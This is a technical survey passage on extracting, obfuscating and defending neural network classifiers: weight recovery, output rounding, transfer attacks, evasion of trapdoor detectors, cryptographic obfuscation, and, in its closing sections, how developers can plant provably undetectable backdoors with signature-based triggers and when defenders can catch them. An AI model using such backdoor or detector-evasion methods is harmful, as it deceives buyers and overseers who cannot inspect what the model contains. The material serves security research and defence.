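If a developer merges C and W into one chain and then disguises the weights, the attacker recovers a network that normally differs from the merged one only in the order and scale of its units. These differences don't affect the zeros between C and W, so the search for unconnected groups works as it does on an undisguised file. Recovery also removes some of the disguise. It leaves out a cancelling group of dummy units, because the group causes no bend in the output, and it recovers a unit split into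 copies as a single unit.

The plainly joined attractor model makes extraction harder because it divides its scores by their total size, so they are no longer piecewise linear. The attacker would have to read the sum before this division or use the labels, which the division doesn't change.

If W is the version based on quantization index modulation, an attacker may be able to tell the parts apart by their bends alone. For a pixel with a step size of 3, W's distance measure changes direction about 85 times between black and white, once every three brightness levels. Each of these bends depends on a single pixel, while a unit in C's first layer normally reads a whole patch. An attacker could therefore change one pixel and look for evenly spaced bends. Nobody has tested this. Recovering all of W would be very slow because it has so many bends, but an attacker who wants C only needs to recognise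 W's bends in order to discard them.

Exact recovery is much less useful against a fused or distilled model. It returns the weights of a single network, which an attacker with white-box access already has, but doesn't separate what the shared layers compute.

### Training and rounding against recovery

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed making the units in a layer resemble each other by adding a term to the training loss that penalises the distance between their weights. Units with similar weights switch at almost the same inputs, so an attacker who crosses one bend usually crosses several and measures their combined effect. Retraining this way changed accuracy by less than 1%, and the defence adds no computation when the model runs. Existing attacks recovered the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours but had not recovered the protected ones when the tests ended.

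Their explanation has a gap, however. Kurian and Aysu use two units with identical weights, (a₁, a₂) = (b₁, b₂), and outgoing weights c₁ and c₂. They conclude that the attacker gets the wrong ratio between the two incoming weights. But the ratio they derive simplifies to the right one:

$$\frac{c_1 a_2 + c_2 b_2}{c_1 a_1 + c_2 b_1} = \frac{(c_1 + c_2)\,a_2}{(c_1 + c_2)\,a_1} = \frac{a_2}{a_1}$$

Two identical units behave like one unit with a larger outgoing weight, and the attacker can recover them as one, so the protection must come from units that are similar but not identical. A mixture of two similar units is close to both, so an attacker who recovers the mixture makes only a small error at first, though errors grow in deeper layers. Someone who only wants a usable C might accept an approximate result. The defence also requires retraining, which developers of assembled models often want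 to avoid.

An earlier defence, described in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2021), adds false bends by inserting small convolutional networks between the layers of a model. Each inserted network passes on its input nearly unchanged, with a little noise that places the false bends among the real ones. A server could swap these networks between queries. They require extra computation and slightly reduce accuracy. Chabanne and colleagues judged the protection indirectly, by checking whether adversarial examples for the original model still fooled the modified one, so the result is little evidence of how well a recovery attack would work.

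Rounding the scores is simpler. The 2020 attack measures tiny changes in the output, which rounding erases. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja ran the attack on nine small networks for a 2026 student project at MIT, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. The attack recovered eight from full-precision scores and none from scores rounded to 32 bits. The rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion.

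They then designed an attack that takes large steps. Suppose a model rounds its scores to the nearest 0.01 and the true slope is 0.3. A step of 0.001 changes the score by 0.0003, which rounding usually hides. Scores taken one unit to either side of a point differ by 0.6, or 60 rounding levels, which gives the slope to within 0.005. The attacker makes each step as large as possible without crossing a bend.

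| Rounding | Networks recovered | Change in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 6 of 6 | 1 part in 10 billion |
| 20 bits | 6 of 6 | |
| 18 bits | 5 of 6 | |
| 16 bits | 1 of 6 | 5 parts in a million |
| 14 bits | 0 of 6 | |

Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding has a downside, but even 16-bit rounding does very little harm for most uses. More seriously, the limit may not hold. These networks had one hidden layer of 10 or 20 units, and in a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers, the new attack worked even at 8 bits. Rounding also does nothing against label-only attacks if the model picks the label before rounding. On the attacker's own device, rounding helps only if the attacker can't read the unrounded scores.

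### Attacks prepared on another classifier

An attacker who only wants adversarial examples may not need to learn anything about the protected model. Different classifiers trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so an image that fools one often fools another. Attacks that exploit this are called transfer attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer attacks on the fused attractor model. They trained surrogates with the same architectures on similar labelled datasets (CINIC-10 in place of CIFAR-10, and USPS in place of MNIST) and ran the attacks on the surrogates. The surrogates never learned from the fused model's outputs. The last column shows results with a checker added, a second classifier they made robust through adversarial training. The system raises an alarm if the checker and the fused model disagree about an image.

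| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Undefended | Fused | Fused with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.1% | 73.3% | 12.6% |
| Momentum FGSM (untargeted) | 75.7% | 73.9% | 20.1% |
| PGD | 62.9% | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| DeepFool | 25.1% | 25.3% | 10.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner (targeted) | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The attractors made almost no difference. On MNIST, DeepFool succeeded 46.6% of the time against the fused model and 37.6% against the undefended one. The figures for the fused model appear to count every mislabelled image, including any that the W-based detector would have flagged. The detector would probably catch few of them, because the attacker never followed W's gradients.

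The CIFAR-10 surrogates may have had an unfair advantage because CINIC-10 includes the CIFAR-10 images. Unless Zhang and colleagues removed them, the surrogates trained partly on the target's data. USPS has no overlap with MNIST, though, and FGSM still fooled the fused digit classifier 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the undefended one.

The checker is clearly what stops most of these attacks, and it would do the same for a classifier without attractors. But it may raise more false alarms than the few Zhang and colleagues expect. They reason that both classifiers are accurate on clean images, but adversarial training usually lowers accuracy by several percentage points. If the checker is right on 79% of clean images and the fused model on 89%, they must disagree on at least 10%, twice the false-alarm rate in the main experiments. The attacker in this test also did not try to fool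 the checker. A more determined attacker could train a robust surrogate as well and look for images that push both surrogates towards the same wrong label.

### Getting round a trap without removing it

The trapdoor defence is the one most similar to the attractors. The developer plants a backdoor in the classifier. Attacks tend to find this shortcut, so the altered images produce hidden features similar to those of the trigger pattern. A detector stores the pattern's average features as a signature and flags any image whose features point in nearly the same direction.

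Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, defeated the first version of the honeypot defense in two and a half hours. His attack looks for an image that the classifier mislabels and whose features are unlike the signature. Whenever the label is still right, the attack changes the image to make the label wrong, in a direction that doesn't make the image easier to detect. Once the label is wrong, the attack changes the image only to evade the detector. The detector, set to flag 10% of clean images, caught none of the adversarial ones.

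Carlini's attack needs the signature, which an attacker can estimate without secret access by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the resulting features. This works because the defence can detect attacks only if their features resemble the signature. *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, the paper that introduced trapdoors, reports that the detector caught more attacks when the attacker had to estimate the signature this way, but that the estimate could probably be improved.

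The developers responded by making the detector ignore a random selection of units. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) then reported an attack that evaded a version with this change on CIFAR-10, and the developers confirmed that the adversarial images escaped their detector.

Zhang and colleagues argue that attractors are better founded than trapdoors, because the definition of an attractor requires the gradients to lead towards it. To show the difference, they described a classifier with a trapdoor that traps nobody. It uses a detector D(x) to switch between an ordinary classifier and a pattern reader:

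$$M(x) = D(x)\,W(x) + (1 - D(x))\,C(x)$$

On a clean image, D is close to zero, so the gradients are almost the same as C's. The model still gives the right answers on both clean and patterned images, which is all that trapdoor training requires.

An attack like Carlini's might also work on attractors. An attacker with the detector could look for images that M mislabels and that leave W's scores normal. Without the detector, they would have to estimate what W responds to. The fused model makes this easier than the joined one, because its spread-spectrum decoder ties each class to one fixed pattern. If an attacker pushed many images towards "cat" and averaged the changes, the parts specific to each image would tend to cancel, leaving something closer to the pattern.

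### Buyers who pool their copies

In the per-buyer design, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 after a first version in 2021, each buyer's copy has different attractors. Buyers can still find adversarial examples on their own copy, but the attractors are meant to make those examples fail on other copies. On a collection of German traffic signs, 0.5% of the examples from one label-only attack also worked on another copy, compared with 6.5% when the seller instead trained a separate classifier for each buyer.

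Every copy in this design contains the same C, so a buyer who removed the attractors could attack C directly, and the resulting adversarial examples would probably work on every copy. The design therefore assumes black-box access, enforced where necessary by a TEE or a chip with the parameters built in.

Buyers who can't remove the attractors can weaken them by combining copies. If n buyers average the sums that their copies compute, they get

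$$C(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i(x)$$

Averaging over n copies leaves the gradient of C unchanged. If the gradients of the W_i are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the attractors' gradient is ten times as large as C's in a single copy, it is twice as large when averaged over 25 copies and the same size when averaged over 100.

In *Adaptive Attractors* (2023), Zhang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with a version of DeepFool that combines the outputs of all the colluders' copies. The attack's success rate on a victim's copy rose roughly linearly with the number of colluders. The researchers expect it to reach 100% with enough copies.

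Of two simple simulations, the better match to the results was one in which every copy has some weak regions from the shared classifier and some from its own attractors. An image in a shared region fools every copy, and requiring an example to work on many copies at once steers the search towards those regions.

Their remedy, adaptive attractors, multiplies W_i by a weight α that depends on the gap between the classifier's two highest scores for the image. The weight is large when the gap is small, because attacks near a class boundary tend to exploit C itself. It is also large when the gap is wide, because strong attractors can't change the label there. In between, it is close to zero. The weight changes as an attack moves the image, so the target of the attack's search keeps changing.

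| CIFAR-10 | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (96.3% without attractors) | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success on the attacker's own copy: boundary attack | 59.1% | 28.8% |
| Success on the attacker's own copy: HopSkipJump | 97.5% | 44.3% |
| Success on the attacker's own copy: GeoDA | 94.8% | 25.6% |

With adaptive attractors, the collusion attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. For a second attack, Zhang and colleagues changed the boundary attack, which uses only labels, to require that an image fool every colluder's copy. Its success rate rose more slowly than with fixed attractors, but the attack could handle only ten copies, and they could not tell whether the success rate was levelling off or still climbing.

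The 15% figure also applies only to colluders who combine complete copies. Adaptive attractors make it easier for an attacker with more than black-box access to separate C from the attractors. The device needs C's own scores to choose the weight α, so it must compute C(x) for every image before adding any attractors. An attacker who can read memory at that point can query C alone.

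## What does cryptography prove possible and impossible?

Cryptographers have proved that no method can rewrite every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its answers. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), is possible if certain mathematical problems are hard. It would hide the parts of an assembled classifier as well as any program of the same size that computes the same function. But this doesn't guarantee that the parts stay hidden, and iO still requires far too much computation for an image classifier.

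### The virtual black box

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) defined an ideal called virtual black-box obfuscation and proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program, a result they first published in 2001. They treat a program P as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An obfuscator O turns P into a circuit O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. O is a virtual black-box obfuscator if anything an attacker can efficiently compute from O(P) could also be computed efficiently just by querying P.

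The formal version considers an attacker A who reads O(P) and outputs a single bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about P. For every efficient A there must be an efficient simulator S that does almost as well without the code:

$$\big|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|}) = 1]\big| \le \nu(|P|)$$

Here S^P means that S can query P, and S also knows P's size, |P|. The error ν shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as |P| grows.

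If a developer could obfuscate the attractor model M this way, someone with the file would be no better off than someone sending unlimited queries to a server. They could still train a surrogate or try adversarial examples prepared on another classifier, since both need only queries.

### Two programs that give away a secret

The impossibility proof uses two small programs built around random secret strings α and β, each k bits long. Call them a lock and a tester:

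$$\mathrm{Lock}(x) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x = \alpha \\ 0\ldots0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{Test}(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\alpha) = \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tester takes the code of another program as its input.

An attacker who can only send queries can't tell the real lock from a dummy that always returns zeros. The lock returns zeros unless they guess α, and the tester returns 0 unless they submit a program that turns α into β. With 128-bit secrets, they have practically no chance of doing either.

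An attacker who has the code can run the tester on the lock. The tester outputs 1 for the real lock and almost certainly 0 for the dummy, so the attacker learns one bit that queries would not have revealed. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because an obfuscated lock must still turn α into β and an obfuscated tester must still recognise a program that does.

Barak and colleagues combined the lock and the tester into a single program that nobody can obfuscate, with an extra input bit that selects between them. The attacker separates the two again by fixing that bit. For circuits, the obfuscated lock may be too large to fit into the tester's input, so Barak and colleagues used a more elaborate tester based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

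### What the theorem rules out and what it leaves open

The theorem rules out a virtual black-box obfuscator that works on every program. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, makes occasional errors, or has to hide only one bit chosen in advance.

Limiting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't help much either. If factoring large numbers is hard, some threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers are impossible to obfuscate in this sense. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, and a couple of ReLU units can do the same, so the same is then true of some neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

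The theorem does not, however, settle whether any particular useful function can be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and an image classifier has no obvious reason to contain anything like it. Some functions can be obfuscated securely under suitable assumptions. The standard example is a password check, where the developer stores a scrambled version of the password and the program scrambles each guess and compares it with the stored version.

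The prospects for obfuscation are worse if the attacker also has information related to the program. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argue that the impossibility then extends well beyond contrived examples. People who attack classifiers often have related information, such as the public model the developer started from.

### Functions that queries reveal completely

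The lock works because nobody can learn it from queries. If queries are enough to reconstruct a program exactly, holding the code gives no advantage. Barak and colleagues call such functions trivially obfuscatable, because the obfuscator can run the reconstruction procedure and publish the result. This satisfies the definition but protects nothing, since anyone with query access could produce the same program.

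A linear score for a CIFAR-10 image multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds the products to a constant. The score of a black image reveals the constant, and the scores of 3,072 images, each with a different value switched on, reveal the weights. No obfuscation can therefore hide the weights or the constant. The attacks in the last section also use queries to recover the weights of small ReLU networks, but they need far more.

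Queries can reveal the whole function without revealing its parts. For example, if C and W are linear, with weights c and w, the attacker recovers only c + w. Merging two ReLU networks does not hide them in this way, because recovering the merged network normally exposes the two unconnected blocks.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), that their proof doesn't rule out. An obfuscator O achieves iO if, for any two programs P₁ and P₂ of equal size that compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell O(P₁) from O(P₂). For example, P₁ might compute (a + b)² and P₂ might compute a² + 2ab + b². If one program is shorter, the developer can first pad it with gates that do nothing. After obfuscation, an efficient attacker shouldn't be able to tell which formula the developer started with.

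On its own, this doesn't guarantee that the obfuscated program hides anything. An extremely slow obfuscator could search through all circuits in a fixed order and output the smallest one that computes the same function as the original program. It would turn any two equivalent programs into the same circuit, so it is a perfect iO, but that circuit may be easy to read.

Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, gave the definition a more useful meaning. They call an obfuscator best-possible if its output leaks only what every program of the same size and function would also leak. They proved that any efficient iO has this property, and the argument is short:

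1. Suppose an attacker can compute some piece of information from O(P₁).
2. Take any other program P₂ with the same size and function. Anyone who has P₂ can obfuscate it themselves and run the same attack on O(P₂).
3. Since nobody can efficiently tell O(P₁) from O(P₂), the attack must give indistinguishable results on both.
4. P₂ would therefore have given away the same information.

Goldwasser and Rothblum stress that this guarantee is relative. Their example is ordered binary decision diagrams, a restricted format for programs that read their input bits in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which a program can find quickly, so outputting that diagram is a perfect iO within the format. But anyone can read the password from any diagram of a password check, including the smallest, so even the best possible obfuscation can't hide it.

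### What iO would do for an assembled classifier

For the attractor model, iO would hide C if at least one other program of the same size computed exactly the same function without revealing C. The developer wouldn't have to find that program. In the simplest case, where the parts are linear, a program can store only the sum c + w, padded to the size of the original, so an obfuscated version of the original can't reveal more than c + w. For deep networks, it is unclear whether a program that hides C exists.

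The fused model that Zhang and colleagues trained gives slightly different scores from the plainly joined model. iO's guarantee covers only programs that agree on every input, so a proof that the fused model hides C would not carry over to the joined one. The developer could instead apply iO to the fused model, and the result would be at least as hard to take apart as the fused model itself.

The guarantee also can't protect anything that the product's outputs reveal. Suppose a device runs an obfuscated M that returns all its scores, and also runs W separately for the detector. M divides the sum C(x) + W(x) by its total size, N(x), and iO might hide that number. But if C's scores are probabilities that add up to 1, the attacker can calculate it:

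$$N(x) = \frac{1 + \sum_i W_i(x)}{\sum_i M_i(x)}, \qquad C(x) = N(x)\,M(x) - W(x)$$

This works on every program that computes M, including the best-possible one. The developer would have to obfuscate the classifier, the decoder and the detector as one program that returns only a label or an alarm.

### From networks to circuits and back

Cryptographers define indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) for circuits of logic gates, but neural networks compute with real numbers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply iO to a network by converting it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscating the circuit, and converting the result back into a network.

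The conversion to a circuit keeps only the first k binary digits of each input value, so it introduces an error. The size of the error depends on how steep the network is. Suppose its inputs and its output lie between 0 and 1, and changing every input value by at most d changes the output by at most L × d. The circuit's output then differs from the network's by at most L/2^k. Converting back adds an error of up to 6L/2^k, as their bounds imply, which gives a total of

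$$|f(x) - \tilde{f}(x)| \le \frac{7L}{2^k}$$

where f is the original network and f̃ the obfuscated one. Each extra digit halves the bound. With L = 100, keeping the error below 0.001 takes 20 digits per value, or 61,440 input bits for a CIFAR-10 image. A product that accepts only ordinary image files needs just eight digits per value, which makes 24,576 bits for CIFAR-10 and 6,272 for MNIST.

Precision matters more for the attractor defence than for an ordinary classifier, because the attractors depend on the slopes of the scores and the bound covers only the scores themselves. For instance, keeping only five bits per pixel would merge each group of eight neighbouring brightness levels into one and destroy a ripple in W that repeats every six levels.

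Kalavasis and colleagues prove that both conversions take polynomial time and produce a circuit and a network of polynomial size. The time and size therefore don't grow exponentially with the original network, but they can still be enormous. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

### What iO costs and what it assumes

The iO step is the main obstacle. In 2017, researchers obfuscated a program that only checks whether 32 input bits are all 1. This took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte file. By estimates at the time, an obfuscated version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, would have filled 18 petabytes and taken about 272 years to run once.

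Constructions have improved since then, but *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) still describes iO as "far from practical". It builds iO from functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the hidden data. Earlier methods did this by running the encryption again for every input bit. Suegami and colleagues replaced that step with matrix products, which they estimate are at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. The step now takes a negligible share of the running time, and nearly all the rest goes into decryption, which is still very slow.

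iO is unnecessary for very short inputs. With 20 input bits, a developer can publish a table of all the roughly one million answers, which reveals nothing beyond what queries would. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of an Ethereum research project, set a target of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. It describes this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. A single MNIST image has 98 times as many bits as the 64-bit target, and the classifier that processes it is also a large program.

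All of these constructions depend on some problem being hard, so the choice of problem matters. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that an efficient iO secure against attackers with unlimited computing power would contradict a standard conjecture in complexity theory, even if it handled only very simple formulas.

In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built iO from problems that cryptographers had already studied extensively. But Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, point out that the constructions from well-founded assumptions are not secure against quantum computers. Researchers have therefore turned to lattice problems such as learning with errors (LWE), which ArrowCloak's designers also invoked. So far, plain LWE has not been enough, and recent proposals add newer assumptions:

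- Suegami and colleagues combine LWE with two variants, private-coin evasive LWE and all-product LWE. They introduced the second themselves and explain why a known attack doesn't break it. Their security argument for general programs also relies on an idealised model of pseudorandom functions.
- Cini and colleagues use NTRU, an older lattice problem, together with a new variant called equivocal LWE.
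- Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, propose the assumption in their title after other researchers found weaknesses in earlier ones, which had given the attacker hints about an LWE secret.
- Montgomery and Patranabis (2025), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs*, start from keyed functions whose outputs can be combined to add or multiply the keys.

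Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, warn that all current lattice-based iO candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions, and that researchers have broken many of them. They ask whether LWE alone would be enough to turn an obfuscator for a smaller class of programs into iO for all programs. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, extend what iO could do once it exists, using it to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length.

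### The record of obfuscation without proofs

Developers who find iO impractical use methods with no proof of security, including the masks and disguises described in earlier sections. Of these methods, white-box cryptography has the longest public record of attacks. It is meant to hide a secret key inside an encryption program that the attacker can read, run and modify. Copy-protection systems and mobile payment apps use it.

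The first white-box designs, from 2003, turned a cipher into a network of lookup tables and scrambled each table with small random encodings. No single table contained any information about the key. In 2004, three cryptographers broke the scheme by analysing several tables together. Attackers also quickly broke most later designs for standard ciphers. As of January 2023, they had broken every publicly known white-box design for a standard symmetric cipher.

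In 2016, researchers showed that much of this work could be automated by adapting power analysis, which normally measures a chip's electricity use, to the values a program handles as it runs. The attacker looks for statistical links between those values and guesses about the key, without having to understand the disguised code. Tools that recover models from phones by recording the models' values exploit the same weakness.

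The WhibOx contests tested white-box designs directly. Designers submitted obfuscated programs, and anyone could try to extract the keys.

| Contest | Target | Submissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | Attackers broke all of them, the strongest after 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | Three survived the contest but fell 51 days after publication |
| 2021 | ECDSA, a signature scheme | 97 | Attackers broke all of them within two days |
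| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Attackers broke all of them, the strongest after almost five days |

All 265 programs were eventually broken. This is strong evidence against relying for long on obfuscation without a security proof, though hiding a classifier is a somewhat different problem. The contestants knew which algorithm each program contained and could check a recovered key exactly. Someone trying to extract C can't check its weights this way, but needs only an approximate copy.

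### Hiding a backdoor with the same tools

Strong obfuscation would also help a dishonest developer, because a company that buys an obfuscated classifier can't easily check what else it contains. W shows that a model can include a second function that rarely affects its answers.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that developers can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Kalavasis and colleagues describe two versions. One works on any model and uses a digital signature as the trigger. A tester who can only send queries can't find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The other stays hidden even from people who can read the weights, but it works only on certain models, such as those that use random Fourier features. To plant it, the developer draws the initial random weights from a rigged distribution that looks like the usual one, then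 trains the model honestly.

Using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to any trained network that the developer would have obfuscated anyway. The backdoor's trigger consists of a secret seed s* and a signature on the rest of the input, both placed in the input's least significant digits, where they barely change an image. The program runs the seed through a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches λ bits into 2λ bits that look random, and compares the result with a stored value G(s*). If they match and the signature is valid, the program returns the answer the developer chose.

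The proof that nobody can detect this has two steps:

1. Replace G(s*) with a truly random string of the same length. No efficient attacker can notice, because the generator's output looks random.
2. G can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings, so the random string almost certainly matches no seed. The backdoor can then never open, and the program computes exactly the same function as the clean one. By the definition of iO, nobody can tell the two apart after obfuscation.

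Because of the signature, someone who sees many triggered inputs still can't make a new one without the signing key. A buyer could remove this particular trigger by rounding every input, but Kalavasis and colleagues write that they could modify their attacks to withstand the defences they considered.

### When a defender can catch a backdoor

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, a defender might still recognise an input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem as a game:

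1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F that gives a different answer at x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and test it on random inputs. The trigger x* has to be random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing it, they could make the clean function look like the backdoored one, and no defence would work.

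With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). Otherwise the attacker has enough freedom to change the answer at the trigger without making the function look unusual.

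The winning strategy resembles distillation. The defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, uses that sample to predict the label of the input in question, and compares the prediction with the function's answer. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the bounds in the proof give the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning with samples of about 200,000 inputs.

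This strategy can take exponential time. But if a fast algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, and the defence is then fast too. Some classes are easy to defend even though they are hard to learn, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues constructed one in that model.

Reading the code can also be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input bits and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches a particular leaf 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf, so the defender can reject any input that ends at one.

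Christiano and colleagues proved that, if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, no efficient strategy can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits. In their proof, the clean function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The backdoored version contains a modified key that works everywhere except at x*, along with the opposite answer for x*. If it contained the correct answer instead, it would compute the same function as the clean version, and iO would make the two indistinguishable. Replacing the correct answer with the opposite one is also undetectable, because the modified key doesn't reveal which answer is correct.

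This theorem doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary image classifiers are impossible to catch. Those classifiers were learned from examples, which is impossible for a pseudorandom function. A buyer who distrusts an obfuscated classifier could train a new one on its outputs for ordinary images, then inspect any input on which the two disagree.
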